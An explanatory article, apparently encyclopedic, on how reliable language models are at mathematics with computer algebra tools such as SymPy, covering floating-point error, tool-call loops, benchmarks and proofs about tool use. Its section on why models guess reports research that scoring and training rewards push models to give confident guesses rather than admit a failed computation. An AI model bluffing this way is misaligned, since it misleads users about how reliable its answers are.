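# How reliable language models are at mathematics when they can use symbolic computation

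## Language models, computer algebra and how the two are connected

A language model is a program that generates text by predicting what is likely to follow the text so far. A computer algebra system (CAS), such as SymPy, SageMath or Mathematica, is software that manipulates mathematical expressions exactly. Many current chatbots and programming interfaces connect the two. Given an equation or an integral, the model can write a short program, have it run, and use the output in its answer. The reliability of that answer depends on the model, the software and how they exchange information.

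Computer algebra is much older than language models. The physicist Martinus Veltman wrote Schoonschip, a program for calculations in particle physics, in 1963, and Carl Engelman built the general system MATHLAB a year later. Language models could not write usable code for such systems until the early 2020s.

### Tokens and reasoning models

A language model works on tokens, which are short units of text such as a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. As Carbone (2025) explains in *Advancing Mathematics Research with Generative AI*, the model has a finite vocabulary of tokens and, given a sequence *t*₁, …, *t*ₖ, computes the probability *P*(*t*ₖ₊₁ | *t*₁, …, *t*ₖ) for every token that could come next. The program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the sequence and repeats the computation on the longer sequence. The choice usually involves some chance, so asking the same question twice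 can produce different working and sometimes a different answer.

A language model produces mathematics the same way it produces any other text. When it writes "17 × 24 = 408" without using a tool, it produces "408" as a likely continuation, without running a separate multiplication routine. Training makes the likely continuation correct very often, and for current models this includes hard problems. The correct answer is still only probable, whereas a multiplication routine gives 408 every time.

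Reasoning models are language models that write long working before they answer, where they may try an approach, test an intermediate result and go back. Carbone describes one way to train them, process supervision, in which developers reward correct intermediate steps as well as a correct final answer. The working consists of tokens like any other text, so every later prediction depends on it, and a good intermediate line makes a good next line more likely. A program's output can enter the sequence in the same way, which makes tool use possible.

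A reasoning model with a tool still does much of its algebra in prose, and readers often have to look closely at a solution to see which lines came from software. Carbone's further claim that reasoning models no longer predict mathematical answers, but instead predict the algorithms that find them, is therefore too simple.

### Exact and floating-point arithmetic

A program can do arithmetic approximately or exactly, and one third shows the difference. As the Python documentation's *Floating-Point Arithmetic* points out, one third is 0.333… as a decimal, and no finite number of digits gives it exactly. Ordinary computer arithmetic has the same problem in base 2. It uses floating-point numbers, which on most machines keep 53 significant binary digits, and the nearest such number to one third is 6004799503160661/2⁵⁴, which is too small by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. A CAS can instead store one third as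 a pair of whole numbers, 1 and 3, as Pedregosa's short tutorial *Sympy* shows with SymPy's Rational type. Multiplying that object by 3 gives exactly 1.

Floating-point error is small and often invisible. Three floating-point copies of one third add up to exactly 1 because the final sum happens to round to 1, but Python reports that three copies of 0.1 do not equal 0.3. According to the Python documentation, the error on most machines is no more than about one part in 2⁵³ per operation, which is too small to matter for most engineering purposes.

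Rounding can ruin a result when two nearly equal numbers are subtracted. *SymPy* (Meurer, Smith, Paprocki and colleagues, 2017), the developers' paper on the library, gives the example cos(*e*⁻¹⁰⁰) − 1. For small *u*, cos *u* is close to 1 − *u*²/2, so the true value is about −*e*⁻²⁰⁰/2, or −6.9 × 10⁻⁸⁸. A program that first evaluates the cosine to 25 digits gets 1, subtracts 1 and prints 0. If SymPy receives the whole expression before any rounding, it raises its working precision as needed and prints the right value.

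SymPy can represent square roots exactly, as well as fractions. *Sympy*, a set of course notes from Drexel University, gives the example of √8, which Python's ordinary square-root function returns as 2.8284271247461903 and SymPy returns as 2√2. Many mathematical problems require an exact answer like 2√2 rather than a decimal.

A program can switch from exact to approximate arithmetic without anyone noticing. In Mathematica, a single decimal point is enough to cause this. According to Wolfram's *More about Numbers*, 1/2 + 1/3 gives an exact fraction, while 1/2. + 1/3 gives an approximate number. With SymPy, the usual cause is Python itself. If a program contains (2/3)*x, Python first computes 2/3 in floating point, and SymPy receives only the rounded result. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Python integer divisions should be fractions* explains this and recommends writing 2*x/3 instead,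 so that SymPy handles the division.

### What a computer algebra system does

A CAS stores an expression as a tree. For *xy* + 2, the top of the tree is an addition, and below it are the number 2 and a multiplication, which has *x* and *y* below it. Every operation takes such trees as input and produces new ones. Much of the computation in the problems that people give to language models uses four operations, and Pedregosa's tutorial has a short SymPy example of each.

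| Operation | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Solve | *x*⁴ − 1 = 0 | −1, 1, −*i*, *i* |
| Integrate | log *x* | *x* log *x* − *x* |
| Simplify | (*x* + *xy*)/*x* | *y* + 1 |
| Factor | *x*⁴ − 3*x*² + 1 | (*x*² − *x* − 1)(*x*² + *x* − 1) |

These operations differ in what they guarantee. According to Meurer and colleagues, SymPy's factor function is guaranteed to split a polynomial with rational coefficients into factors that can't be factored further over the rationals. The simplify function tries a series of routines and rules of thumb, and it has no such guarantee because "simple" has no exact mathematical definition. Integration can also fail to produce an answer. For example, SymPy returns the integral of *x*ˣ unevaluated.

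SymPy, which Ondřej Čertík started in 2005, is a free library for the programming language Python. It has no language of its own, so a user or a model writes ordinary Python. Many researchers also use it to grade models' answers. SageMath is a larger free system that builds on many existing packages, including SymPy, and covers more of pure mathematics. Its input looks like Python with some changes, so that 1/2 stays an exact fraction and 2^3 means 8 (in plain Python, 2^3 is an operation on binary digits and gives 1). Mathematica is a commercial system from the company Wolfram, with its own programming language.

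### One tool call, step by step

Take a small problem: find the sum of the positive solutions of *x*⁴ − 3*x*² + 1 = 0. Suppose that the model has a code interpreter, an isolated environment in which a model runs code it has written and reads the output. The model may start with a sentence about its plan. It then generates a program, token by token, in a format that marks the text as code to run:

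```python
from sympy import symbols, solve
x = symbols('x')
roots = solve(x**4 - 3*x**2 + 1, x)
print(roots)
print(sum(r for r in roots if r > 0))
```

Generation now pauses while the service that hosts the model passes the code to the interpreter. The interpreter runs it and prints the four roots, (1 ± √5)/2 and (−1 ± √5)/2, followed by the sum of the positive roots, √5. The service adds this output to the sequence of tokens, and the model continues from it as it would from any other text. The model will most likely give √5 as the answer next, but nothing in the mechanism forces its next sentence to agree with the output.

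If the model had left out the line that defines *x*, the interpreter would have stopped and returned the error message "name 'x' is not defined". This message also goes back to the model as text, so the model can use it to write a corrected program. Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, the documentation for running code with its Claude models, describes a version of the tool whose results have separate fields for printed output and error messages, plus a return code that is zero after a successful run. OpenAI says that when code fails in its Code Interpreter, the model can keep rewriting and rerunning it until it succeeds. "Succeeds" here means that the program runs, which does not guarantee that its answer is correct.

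Google's *Code execution*, the equivalent documentation for the Gemini models, shows a complete exchange. The user asks for the sum of the first 50 prime numbers. The model writes a plan and a program that tests numbers one after another. The interpreter prints the primes from 2 to 229 and their total, 5117, and the model repeats the total in a sentence. Because the program prints the primes as well as their sum, a reader can count them and confirm that all 50 are there.

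Such environments limit what a model can do. Google stops any run after 30 seconds and lets the model regenerate failing code up to five times. Google's environment includes SymPy but not SageMath, and users cannot install their own libraries. Anthropic's container has no internet access, so it is also limited to the libraries already installed. Someone who wants SageMath or Mathematica generally has to connect it as a separate tool, or ask the model for the code and run it themselves.

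### Four places where an error can enter

The model has to state the problem correctly before it writes any code. If it drops the word "positive" from the example above and asks for the sum of all solutions, SymPy correctly returns 0, since the roots come in pairs of opposite sign, but this answers a different problem. Such a mistake could easily go unnoticed. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, Claude uses the numerical library NumPy to compute the standard deviation of the numbers 1 to 10 and gets 2.8722813232690143. By default NumPy divides by the number of values, 10, but many statistics problems require the sample standard deviation, which divides by 9 and comes to about 3.03. The program would run without an error even if the problem required the sample version. The software's assumptions about symbols also matter. SymPy, for example, treats *x* as a complex number unless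 the code restricts it.

The code can also contain errors. Carbone lists functions that do not exist in the library, ordinary bugs and boundary cases that the program fails to handle. An invented function at least produces an error message, whereas with a wrong coefficient, such as 2*x**2 in place of 3*x**2, the program above runs without an error and prints 1.

The software can return a wrong result even when the problem and the code are right. This is rarer, but it happens in mature systems. Meurer and colleagues mention a special function, a Meijer G-function, for which past versions of both Maple and Mathematica returned incorrect values at large inputs. If an integral comes back unevaluated or a run hits the time limit, the model has to continue without the result it needed.

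Errors can also occur in the last step, when the model uses the result. It may copy a digit wrongly, add the wrong two roots out of four, or keep an answer it had already reached in its written working. It may also round when it shouldn't. In the standard-deviation example, the model reports "approximately 2.87", which is sensible for a summary of data, but rounding √5 would be a mistake if the answer had to be exact.

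### Three ways to use the tool

In the simplest arrangement, used by the early system PAL, the model translates the whole problem into one program, an interpreter runs it once, and the printed output is the answer. The model never sees the output, so it can't misread it, but it also can't catch an absurd result or fix a program that crashed.

In an interleaved loop, which researchers call tool-integrated reasoning, the model alternates between written reasoning and tool calls as many times as necessary. ToRA was an early example, and the Google, OpenAI and Anthropic tools all support this approach. A model can factor a polynomial, choose what to compute next based on the factors, and fix its code along the way. However, on each pass through the loop the model must again translate into code and read the output, and it can make a mistake in either step.

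A model can also solve the problem itself and use the software only to check its answer. If it has found *x* log *x* − *x* as an integral of log *x*, a CAS can differentiate that expression to check whether the result is log *x*. This is often much easier than finding the integral, because differentiation follows a fixed set of rules and integration does not. A check may not test the whole answer, however. Substituting (1 + √5)/2 into the quartic equation confirms that it is a solution, but does not show whether there are others. A faulty check can also lead the model to abandon a correct answer.

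The arrangement therefore matters when someone reports that a model "used SymPy", because SymPy could have produced the answer, done one factorisation along the way, or confirmed a number the model had found without it.

### Final-answer accuracy

The most common measure of how well any of these arrangements works is final-answer accuracy, the share of problems whose final answer is judged correct, whatever the reasoning behind it. It is easy to apply because it needs only a list of problems with known answers and a way to compare answers. However, a solution that reaches √5 through two mistakes that cancel counts as much as a sound one. The score depends on the grader, since one that compares answers character by character would reject 5^(1/2) where the answer key has √5. It also doesn't distinguish between wrong answers caused by a misread problem, a bug in the code or a fault in the CAS,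 so finding the cause requires reading the working and the code.

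## Why a fluent solution can be wrong, and what exact computation changes

A language model can write out a calculation without performing it. It has learned what a solution looks like from many correct examples, so a wrong line usually has the same form and tone as a right one. How much exact computation helps depends on which errors the model makes and whether it calls the symbolic computation tool at all.

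### Writing a step and carrying it out

Long addition is a good test because the method is simple and fixed. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, to add pairs of random numbers with 1 to 100 digits, with 100 sums at each length. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most of the models already got a noticeable share of sums wrong at 20 digits.

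Most of the wrong sums came from a false carry or from misaligned numbers. In 14 + 25, the units add to 9, so there is nothing to carry and the answer is 39. A model that carries anyway writes 4 as the first digit. These errors happened mainly where a column added to exactly 9 or 10. A model that writes a sum directly starts with the leading digits, even though carries come from the right. With misaligned numbers, the model adds as if one number were shifted a few places sideways. GPT-5 made mostly this mistake, and it did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits long numbers into groups of three digits. This grouping affects the model's accuracy even though it doesn't change how hard the sum is.

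Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, gave eight open reasoning models additions and multiplications of up to ten digits, in base 10 and base 7, with 32 attempts at each problem. The models solved every base-10 addition at least once. They did worst at base-7 multiplication, where on average 40% of the problems had no correct answer in any attempt. The method is the same in both bases, and a program handles either equally well, but people rarely write base-7 arithmetic, so a model has seen few examples of it.

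Writing out the steps can partly replace running code. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly answered 1. Spelling it out broke the count into easy predictions, one for each letter. However, this method is slow, and every line is another chance for error.

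### How errors add up

Suppose a solution has 50 steps and the model has a 99% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. The chance that all 50 are right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. For 100 steps it is 37%. A wrong intermediate value also carries into every later line that uses it. The reasoning in those lines can be correct, which makes the original error hard to find.

The same formula shows how much a small improvement in per-step accuracy helps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) solves it for the number of steps at which the chance of a perfect run falls to *s*. If each step is right with probability *p*, that number is about ln *s* / ln *p*. The chance of a perfect run falls to 50% at 69 steps when per-step accuracy is 99%, and at 693 steps when it is 99.9%. At 99.9%, the 50-step solution is right 95% of the time.

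As Sinha and colleagues point out, the calculation assumes that the accuracy of a step stays constant and that the model never corrects itself. To test the first assumption, they gave models a list of words with a number for each. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Without written reasoning, even the best model in the main test, Qwen3-32B, almost always got the first turn right, but its chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. The researchers then replaced some of the models' earlier answers with wrong ones. The more they replaced, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even the largest ones. An error can therefore make further errors more likely, in which case the constant-accuracy formula is too optimistic.

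By contrast, Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer stayed equally accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Given many words at once, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432. If GPT-5's errors were independent, 80% accuracy over 2,176 steps would mean about one uncorrected error every 9,750 steps.

The steps of a solution also differ in difficulty. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors concentrate in a few key tokens and that the surrounding text largely determines the others. If only 5 of the 50 steps carry a 1% risk and the others are practically certain, the solution is right 95% of the time instead of 60%. This argument concerns the form of the formula, and the number of risky steps varies with the task. In long addition, Bie and colleagues found that false carries largely fit the simple model, with the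 same independent risk at every column that adds to 9 or 10.

Revision is the main reason why 60% is too low for current reasoning models, but it rarely helps once a model has reached an answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models and marked every place where a model reached an answer and then continued. Over 90% of these continuations did not change whether the answer was correct, nearly always because they repeated it, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The work after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1's checks after an answer repaired only five failed answers, all by changing the format.

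Corrections made before the first answer seem to help more than those made after it. In *ReasoningFlow* (2026), when a model checked an intermediate step and explicitly corrected it, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%. A long passage of "let me double-check" after the answer is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues explain why a model that can't finish a problem usually gives an answer instead of saying so. Part of their explanation concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They prove that even if this text contained no errors, a model that can't tell valid statements from plausible false ones would generate false ones. Its error rate would be at least roughly twice the rate at which it misclassifies statements.

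Scoring also encourages guessing. On a test that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing is therefore the best policy whenever the model has any confidence in an answer. Of ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including MATH and Omni-MATH, two collections of competition problems.

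Training can use the same rule. In *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, Bai, Min and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a code interpreter with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for everything else. A wrong answer and an admission of failure both receive −1, so the reward does not favor admitting failure over bluffing. Like final-answer accuracy, it does not depend on the reasoning behind the answer.

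Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* with each question, giving 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for not answering, and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If a model is right with probability *p*, its expected score from answering is *p* − (1 − *p*)·*t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so answering lowers the expected score when the chance of being right is below 90%.

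The proof about scoring describes the best strategy for a test-taker, but it does not measure how much guessing current training has caused. Access to a code interpreter does not remove the incentive to guess. If a program runs out of time, a confident guess still has a higher expected score than admitting that the computation failed.

### The ORCA benchmark

Competition problems are a poor test of the calculations that most people need. In *The ORCA Benchmark*, Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues tested five systems in October 2025 on 500 everyday questions about subjects such as loans, health, physics and statistics. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 63.0% correctly, Grok 4 62.8%, DeepSeek V3.2 52.0%, ChatGPT-5 49.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 45.2%. Rounding and precision problems made up 34.7% of the errors, calculation mistakes 33.4%, wrong formulas 13.4% and wrong assumptions 11.8%.

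A short program would prevent some of these errors. One question asks for the chance of matching exactly five of six lottery numbers drawn from 76. There are 218,618,940 possible draws, and 420 of them match exactly five numbers, so the chance is 1 in 520,521. ChatGPT-5 gave 1 in 401,397. Herambourg and colleagues attribute this to a wrong count of more than two billion draws, but that count would make the chance about 1 in 5.4 million, so the miscount alone can't explain the answer.

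The score also depends on things other than arithmetic. The company behind Omni Calculator, a website of calculators, built the benchmark and took the correct answers from its own calculators. It has a commercial interest in the conclusion that chatbots should leave calculation to dedicated software. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the calculator's display exactly after rounding. On a question about a $50,000 deposit, DeepSeek V3.2 was $1.82 away from the reference answer and got no credit. Another question asks for the adult weight of a six-week-old puppy that weighs 3 kg. The reference answer depends on a rule of thumb that the question does not mention and that exact computation cannot supply.

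In one savings question, a person aged 35 has $40,000, saves $500 a month and earns 7% a year until 67. The calculator gives $1,009,919.76, while Grok 4 gave $1,056,211.38. Herambourg and colleagues attribute the error to a slip in a power of 1.07, but that slip would change the total by only $48. The gap of about $46,292 equals the extra interest from investing every deposit one year earlier. The calculator treats each year's $6,000 as a payment at the end of the year, whereas Grok's total fits payments at the start, and the question does not specify the timing.

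Herambourg and colleagues used the companies' own chat interfaces and do not report whether any of the systems ran code, so the scores can't serve as a baseline for how the same models do on the same problems without code or a CAS. The scores do show that users of these products in late 2025 often got a number that differed from a calculator's.

### What exact computation removes

Bie and colleagues also ran their additions on Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution. The model usually wrote a short Python script. It was the only system tested whose accuracy did not fall substantially as the sums got longer. Its remaining errors came from sums where it did not run code or miscopied the result.

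This success depends on the problem being purely a calculation. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) separates calculation errors from planning errors in Countdown, a puzzle where the solver combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The model, which had no tool, often miscalculated with both three and four numbers, but planning errors were much more common with four. An exact calculator could remove the miscalculations, but the model would still have to choose which numbers to combine.

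The compounding formula also shows how much a tool can help by checking steps. If a program checks the earlier 50-step solution, in which each step has a 99% chance of being right, it might accept every correct step and catch nine out of ten wrong ones, with the model retrying each rejected step until one passes. About one accepted step in a thousand would then be wrong, and the whole solution would be right about 95% of the time. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which reliability depends on the error rate among accepted steps. With the same check, extra attempts make the model less likely to get stuck but do not make accepted steps more accurate. A program that repeats the model's mistaken assumption would catch none of the errors that follow from it.

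Code that runs without an error message is weak evidence that a solution is correct. Bai and colleagues examined 960 solutions to 60 competition problems by one of their trained models. Every piece of code ran without an error message in 36% of the wrong solutions, while at least one piece failed in 39% of the correct ones. An error message can prompt the model to repair its code, but if a program solves the wrong problem and returns a plausible number, the model may stop there. Bai and colleagues attribute the 36% to misleading code, but their count doesn't establish this, because a solution can also go wrong in the prose around a correct program.

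How a model uses its results probably also matters. In *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026) found that stronger models more often check intermediate results and abandon failed attempts. When they added this behavior to the training data, two of three models improved.

### Lin and Xu's theorems

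Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, set out to prove that a tool extends what a model can do. A model's *support* is the set of all texts it has a nonzero probability of producing for a given problem. Because this set includes texts that would never appear in practice, they define the *empirical support* as the texts with a probability of at least ε, a small threshold. Their first theorem states that for some problems and some ε, the empirical support with a tool contains every text in the empirical support without one, plus others.

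The argument uses a random oracle, an imaginary function that assigns a random string of *m* bits to each new input and always returns the same string for the same input. Suppose that a solution needs the value of this function at some point *x*. A model whose tool computes the function can ask for the value. Without the tool, it can only guess, and it succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵐ. If the rest of the solution is equally likely in both cases, then

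*q*(*y*) = *p*(*y*) · 2⁻ᵐ,

where *p*(*y*) is the probability of the solution *y* with the tool and *q*(*y*) its probability without. For *m* = 256 the last factor is smaller than 10⁻⁷⁷, so it is easy to choose an ε that lies between the two probabilities.

This shows that the tool adds solutions. The theorem also requires that the tool remove none, which the proof does not establish. Lin and Xu argue that a model with a tool can always decline to use it and write the same text as before. That gives the text a probability above zero, but not necessarily above ε. Suppose that ε is 0.01 and that a model without a tool finds a certain solution with probability 0.02. If the model is given an interpreter, calls it in 60% of its attempts and writes the old solution only in the others, that probability falls to 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008. The solution is still in the support but, because 0.008 is below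 ε, no longer in the empirical support. Removing the threshold would not fix the theorem, because a probability of 2⁻ᵐ is still above zero and the tool would then add nothing new. The proof therefore establishes only the weaker result that a model with a tool can have a good chance of finding some solutions that it would practically never find without one.

No real function is a random oracle, and a model could in principle work through a real hash function, a fixed recipe that scrambles data, in prose. Lin and Xu's second argument is about how many tokens that would take. A loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens of Python, while a written account of the same search needs a passage for each number. They define the *feasible support* as the strategies that a model can carry out within a token budget *B*. Their second theorem is that for any non-trivial class of algorithmic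 problems there is a problem size *n* such that, for any budget *B*, the feasible support is larger with a tool.

The order of these conditions matters. If each number takes 20 tokens to check in prose, 1,000 numbers take 20,000 tokens, which is too many for a budget of 16,384 but fits within 32,768. No single size is too large for every budget, so the size must depend on the budget. In the proof, the size is chosen after the budget, and once the statement is corrected to match, the argument works for tasks like this one.

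The saving does not apply to every task. Lin and Xu also say that writing a program to solve a large system of linear equations takes a constant number of tokens, but if the problem lists a million coefficients and the model has to copy them into its code, most of the saving disappears. The theorem is also about which strategies a model can carry out, not which problems it can solve. A model without a tool can't add the whole numbers up to ten million one at a time, but it can find the sum with the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

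Both theorems describe what a model with a tool could do. They give no probability that it will call the tool, write the right program or use the output correctly. In Lin and Xu's own results, the tool-trained model ran no code in 4 of 16 attempts at one hard problem. With a training method that rewards early tool use, the average number of calls per problem on one competition rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but accuracy did not measurably change.

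### The experiment on Qwen3-8B

Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, to solve problems with a Python interpreter. They tested it on two years of the AIME, an American school competition with 30 problems a year, and on 512 of the hardest problems from Omni-MATH. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts gave the correct final answer, a measure called pass@*k*.

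| Problems | Text only, 1 attempt | With tool, 1 attempt | Text only, 256 attempts | With tool, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 78.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8% | 68.4% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Omni-MATH, 512 problems | 35.9% | 51.3% | 68.4% | 82.0% |

With 256 attempts per problem on Omni-MATH, the model with the tool solved about 79 problems (15.4% of the total) that the text-only model never solved, and failed on 9 (1.8%) that the text-only model did solve. Allowing this many attempts comes closer to showing what a model can do at all. The single-attempt figures are more relevant to a user who asks once, and the gap there is also about 15 points on these problems.

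The tool probably does not account for the whole gap. According to the captions, the results compare a model that had both a tool and additional training with plain Qwen3-8B, which had neither. Lin and Xu also trained a text-only version, but these figures do not use it. Bai and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by taking one base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, without further training, and changing only the prompt and the access to an interpreter. Given many attempts, this model also solved more problems with code on all four problem sets. Lin and Xu's finding that the tool helps therefore holds up, but exactly how much it helps remains uncertain.

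The tool also helped with problems that don't require heavy computation. Lin and Xu had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how well each problem suits a standard algorithm. The gain was largest on the problems that suit one well, but even on the most abstract problems the tool added about 9 points at 256 attempts. In the solutions Lin and Xu examined, the model used code to test conjectures on examples as well as to calculate. Bai and colleagues found hardly any gain in geometry, where a solution depends on setting up the figure correctly.

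One of Lin and Xu's own examples has this difficulty. The problem concerns polygons with *m* sides of length *a* and *n* sides of a different length *b*, with all their corners on a circle of radius *a* + *b*. It asks how many pairs (*m*, *n*) up to 100 allow such a polygon. The model sets *x* = *a*/(*a* + *b*) and derives the equation

*m* · arcsin(*x*/2) + *n* · arcsin((1 − *x*)/2) = π.

It then writes a program that looks for a solution for each of the 10,000 pairs, and the program prints 940. Lin and Xu present this as a good use of the tool, in which the model turns an abstract problem into a computation.

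The equation sets the sum of the angles at the center of the circle equal to a full turn, which is correct only if the center lies inside the polygon. A triangle with sides of about 1.9715, 1 and 1 has its corners on a circle of radius about 2.97, which is *a* + *b*, but the center lies outside the triangle. The pair (1, 2) therefore belongs in the count, but the program leaves it out. It also leaves out nine other pairs in which *m* or *n* is 1, so the correct total is 950. The code ran without an error and counted the solutions of the equation correctly, but the model had given it the wrong equation.

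## Stating the problem correctly for the software

As the polygon example showed, exact computation does not correct an equation that misstates the problem. The same kind of error can occur in much simpler problems.

Consider a schoolbook problem: the squares of two consecutive positive integers sum to 85, and the task is to find the integers. If *n* is the smaller one, the next is *n* + 1, and the equation is

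*n*² + (*n* + 1)² = 85.

Expanding and simplifying gives *n*² + *n* − 42 = 0, which factors as (*n* − 6)(*n* + 7) = 0, so the roots are 6 and −7. The root −7 gives the pair −7 and −6, whose squares also sum to 85, but the problem requires positive integers, so the answer is 6 and 7. To solve this problem with SymPy, a model has to choose a variable, write the equation, restrict the allowed values, decide whether the numbers are exact and pick the right root.

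### Variables and equations

The variable *n* could also stand for the larger integer, which makes the equation (*n* − 1)² + *n*² = 85, with roots 7 and −6. Both equations are correct. But if the problem asks only for the larger integer, a program that prints the positive root gives 7 with this equation and 6 with the other, and the output doesn't show which integer *n* stood for.

A model might also misread "consecutive" and use *n* and *n* + 2, as in problems about consecutive odd integers. The equation *n*² + (*n* + 2)² = 85 has the roots −1 ± √166/2, or about 5.44 and −7.44. Since these are not integers, something must be wrong. Checking for integer roots always exposes this misreading, because *n*² + (*n* + 1)² is odd for every integer *n* and *n*² + (*n* + 2)² is even, so the two can never equal the same total.

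Many other mistakes give no such sign. If a program drops the word "consecutive" and searches upward for any two positive integers whose squares sum to 85, the first pair it finds is 2 and 9. Both are positive integers, and 4 + 81 is 85, so substituting them back into the equation doesn't reveal the mistake. To find it, someone has to compare the answer with the wording of the problem.

The way a model writes a problem down also affects how often it solves it correctly. In *Solving Math Word Problems by Combining Language Models With Symbolic Solvers*, He-Yueya, Poesia and colleagues (2023) used Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, to compare two forms of translation. PAL turns a whole problem into one program, in which each step calculates a new value from known ones. In the researchers' declarative method, the model introduces variables and states equations one sentence at a time, and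 SymPy solves them.

In one of their problems, Bob tells Alice that if she gives him 3 apples and then takes half of his apples away, he will have 13 left. If Bob has *a* apples now, the sentence translates directly into (*a* + 3)/2 = 13, and the solution is 23. To write a procedure, however, the model has to work backward by doubling 13 and then subtracting 3. The PAL program would run without an error, but it added 3 to 13 and then doubled the result, which gives 32.

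On 222 word problems from algebra textbooks, the declarative method solved 76.3% and PAL solved at best 56.2%. PAL did better on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school problems that more often have a straightforward procedure, solving 73.3% against the declarative method's 69.4%. Breaking the translation into small steps also helped. When the model had to put a whole GSM8K problem into a single equation, accuracy fell to 57.5%.

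Accuracy on GSM8K fell further, to 22.4%, when the model had to solve its equations itself. He-Yueya and colleagues take this as evidence for the value of an external solver, but the comparison overstates that value because their prompt had the model state the answer directly after the equations, without any working. Codex reached 62.5% when it reasoned step by step in prose, only about 7 points below the declarative method with SymPy. Codex was far weaker than current models, so these percentages are of historical interest.

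### Domain and assumptions

The equation for the consecutive integers does not contain the condition that *n* is a positive integer. The code has to supply it, because a SymPy symbol stands for roughly any complex number by default. According to Wolfram, Mathematica's Solve function similarly treats quantities as complex unless they appear in an inequality or the user specifies a domain.

The square root of *x*² shows what difference this makes:

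| Definition of *x* in the code | SymPy's result for sqrt(x**2) |
|---|---|
| No assumption | sqrt(x**2), unchanged |
| real=True | Abs(x), the absolute value |
| positive=True | x |

According to SymPy's *Assumptions* guide, the software simplifies the square root of *x*² only if the result holds for every value *x* could have. The answer *x* would be wrong for *x* = −2, because the square root of *x*² is then 2. The absolute value of *x* is correct for all real numbers but fails for complex ones. If *x* = *i*, the square root of *x*² is *i*, while the absolute value is 1. An answer on the user forum Ask SageMath shows that SageMath has the same rule.

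Missing assumptions can make a result harder to use. SymPy's *Best Practices* gives the example of integrating *e*^(−*ax*) from 0 to infinity. With no assumption about *a*, SymPy returns 1/*a* for values of *a* that meet a condition and the unevaluated integral for all other values. If the code declares *a* positive, the result is 1/*a*. The guide therefore recommends adding every assumption known to hold.

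A false assumption can remove correct solutions. With *n* declared positive, SymPy's solve function returns only *n* = 6 for the consecutive integers problem. If the task had been to find all pairs of consecutive integers, the same declaration would have excluded the pair −7 and −6, with no sign in the output that a solution was missing.

A declaration has this effect only with some functions. SymPy recommends a newer function, solveset, over solve. Solveset ignores assumptions about the unknown and takes the domain as a separate argument. For *x*² + 1 = 0, it returns *i* and −*i* by default and an empty set if the code specifies the real numbers as the domain. A model that declares *n* positive and then calls solveset will still get −7. Even solve does not check assumptions when its input includes an inequality.

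A declaration can also mean less than it appears to. In SymPy, a symbol *x* declared with negative=False can still be a non-real number such as *i*, so code that needs *x* to be zero or positive also has to declare it real.

SymPy treats symbols with the same name but different assumptions as different variables. In an example from *Best Practices*, the code declares *z* positive and then differentiates the string 'z**2' with respect to *z*. SymPy creates a second *z* from the string, without the assumption, and treats it as a constant, so it returns 0 instead of 2*z*, with no error message. The same thing could happen if a model defines a symbol early in a long session and later redefines it with an extra assumption.

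### Exact numbers and decimals

The number 0.7 in a problem may be exactly seven tenths or a measurement rounded to one digit, and the code should reflect which it is. SymPy's Rational converts Python's 0.7 to a fraction that keeps the floating-point error, while nsimplify converts it to 7/10. Decimals can also stop an algebraic method from working. SymPy factors *x*² − 1 into (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1), but it returns the expression unchanged if the code writes the exponent as 2.0.

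An exact result is sometimes less useful than a decimal approximation. In *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins*, Davis and Aaronson (2023) tested GPT-4 in the summer of 2023 with Wolfram Alpha, a service that answers mathematical and factual questions, and OpenAI's Code Interpreter. In a probability problem, Wolfram Alpha returned an exact fraction with 1,521 digits in the numerator and 1,522 in the denominator. GPT-4 could not estimate its value and never requested a decimal. In another problem, which required an answer in astronomical units, Wolfram Alpha returned the correct distance in meters, and GPT-4 failed to get it converted despite making eight calls.

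### Choosing among the solutions

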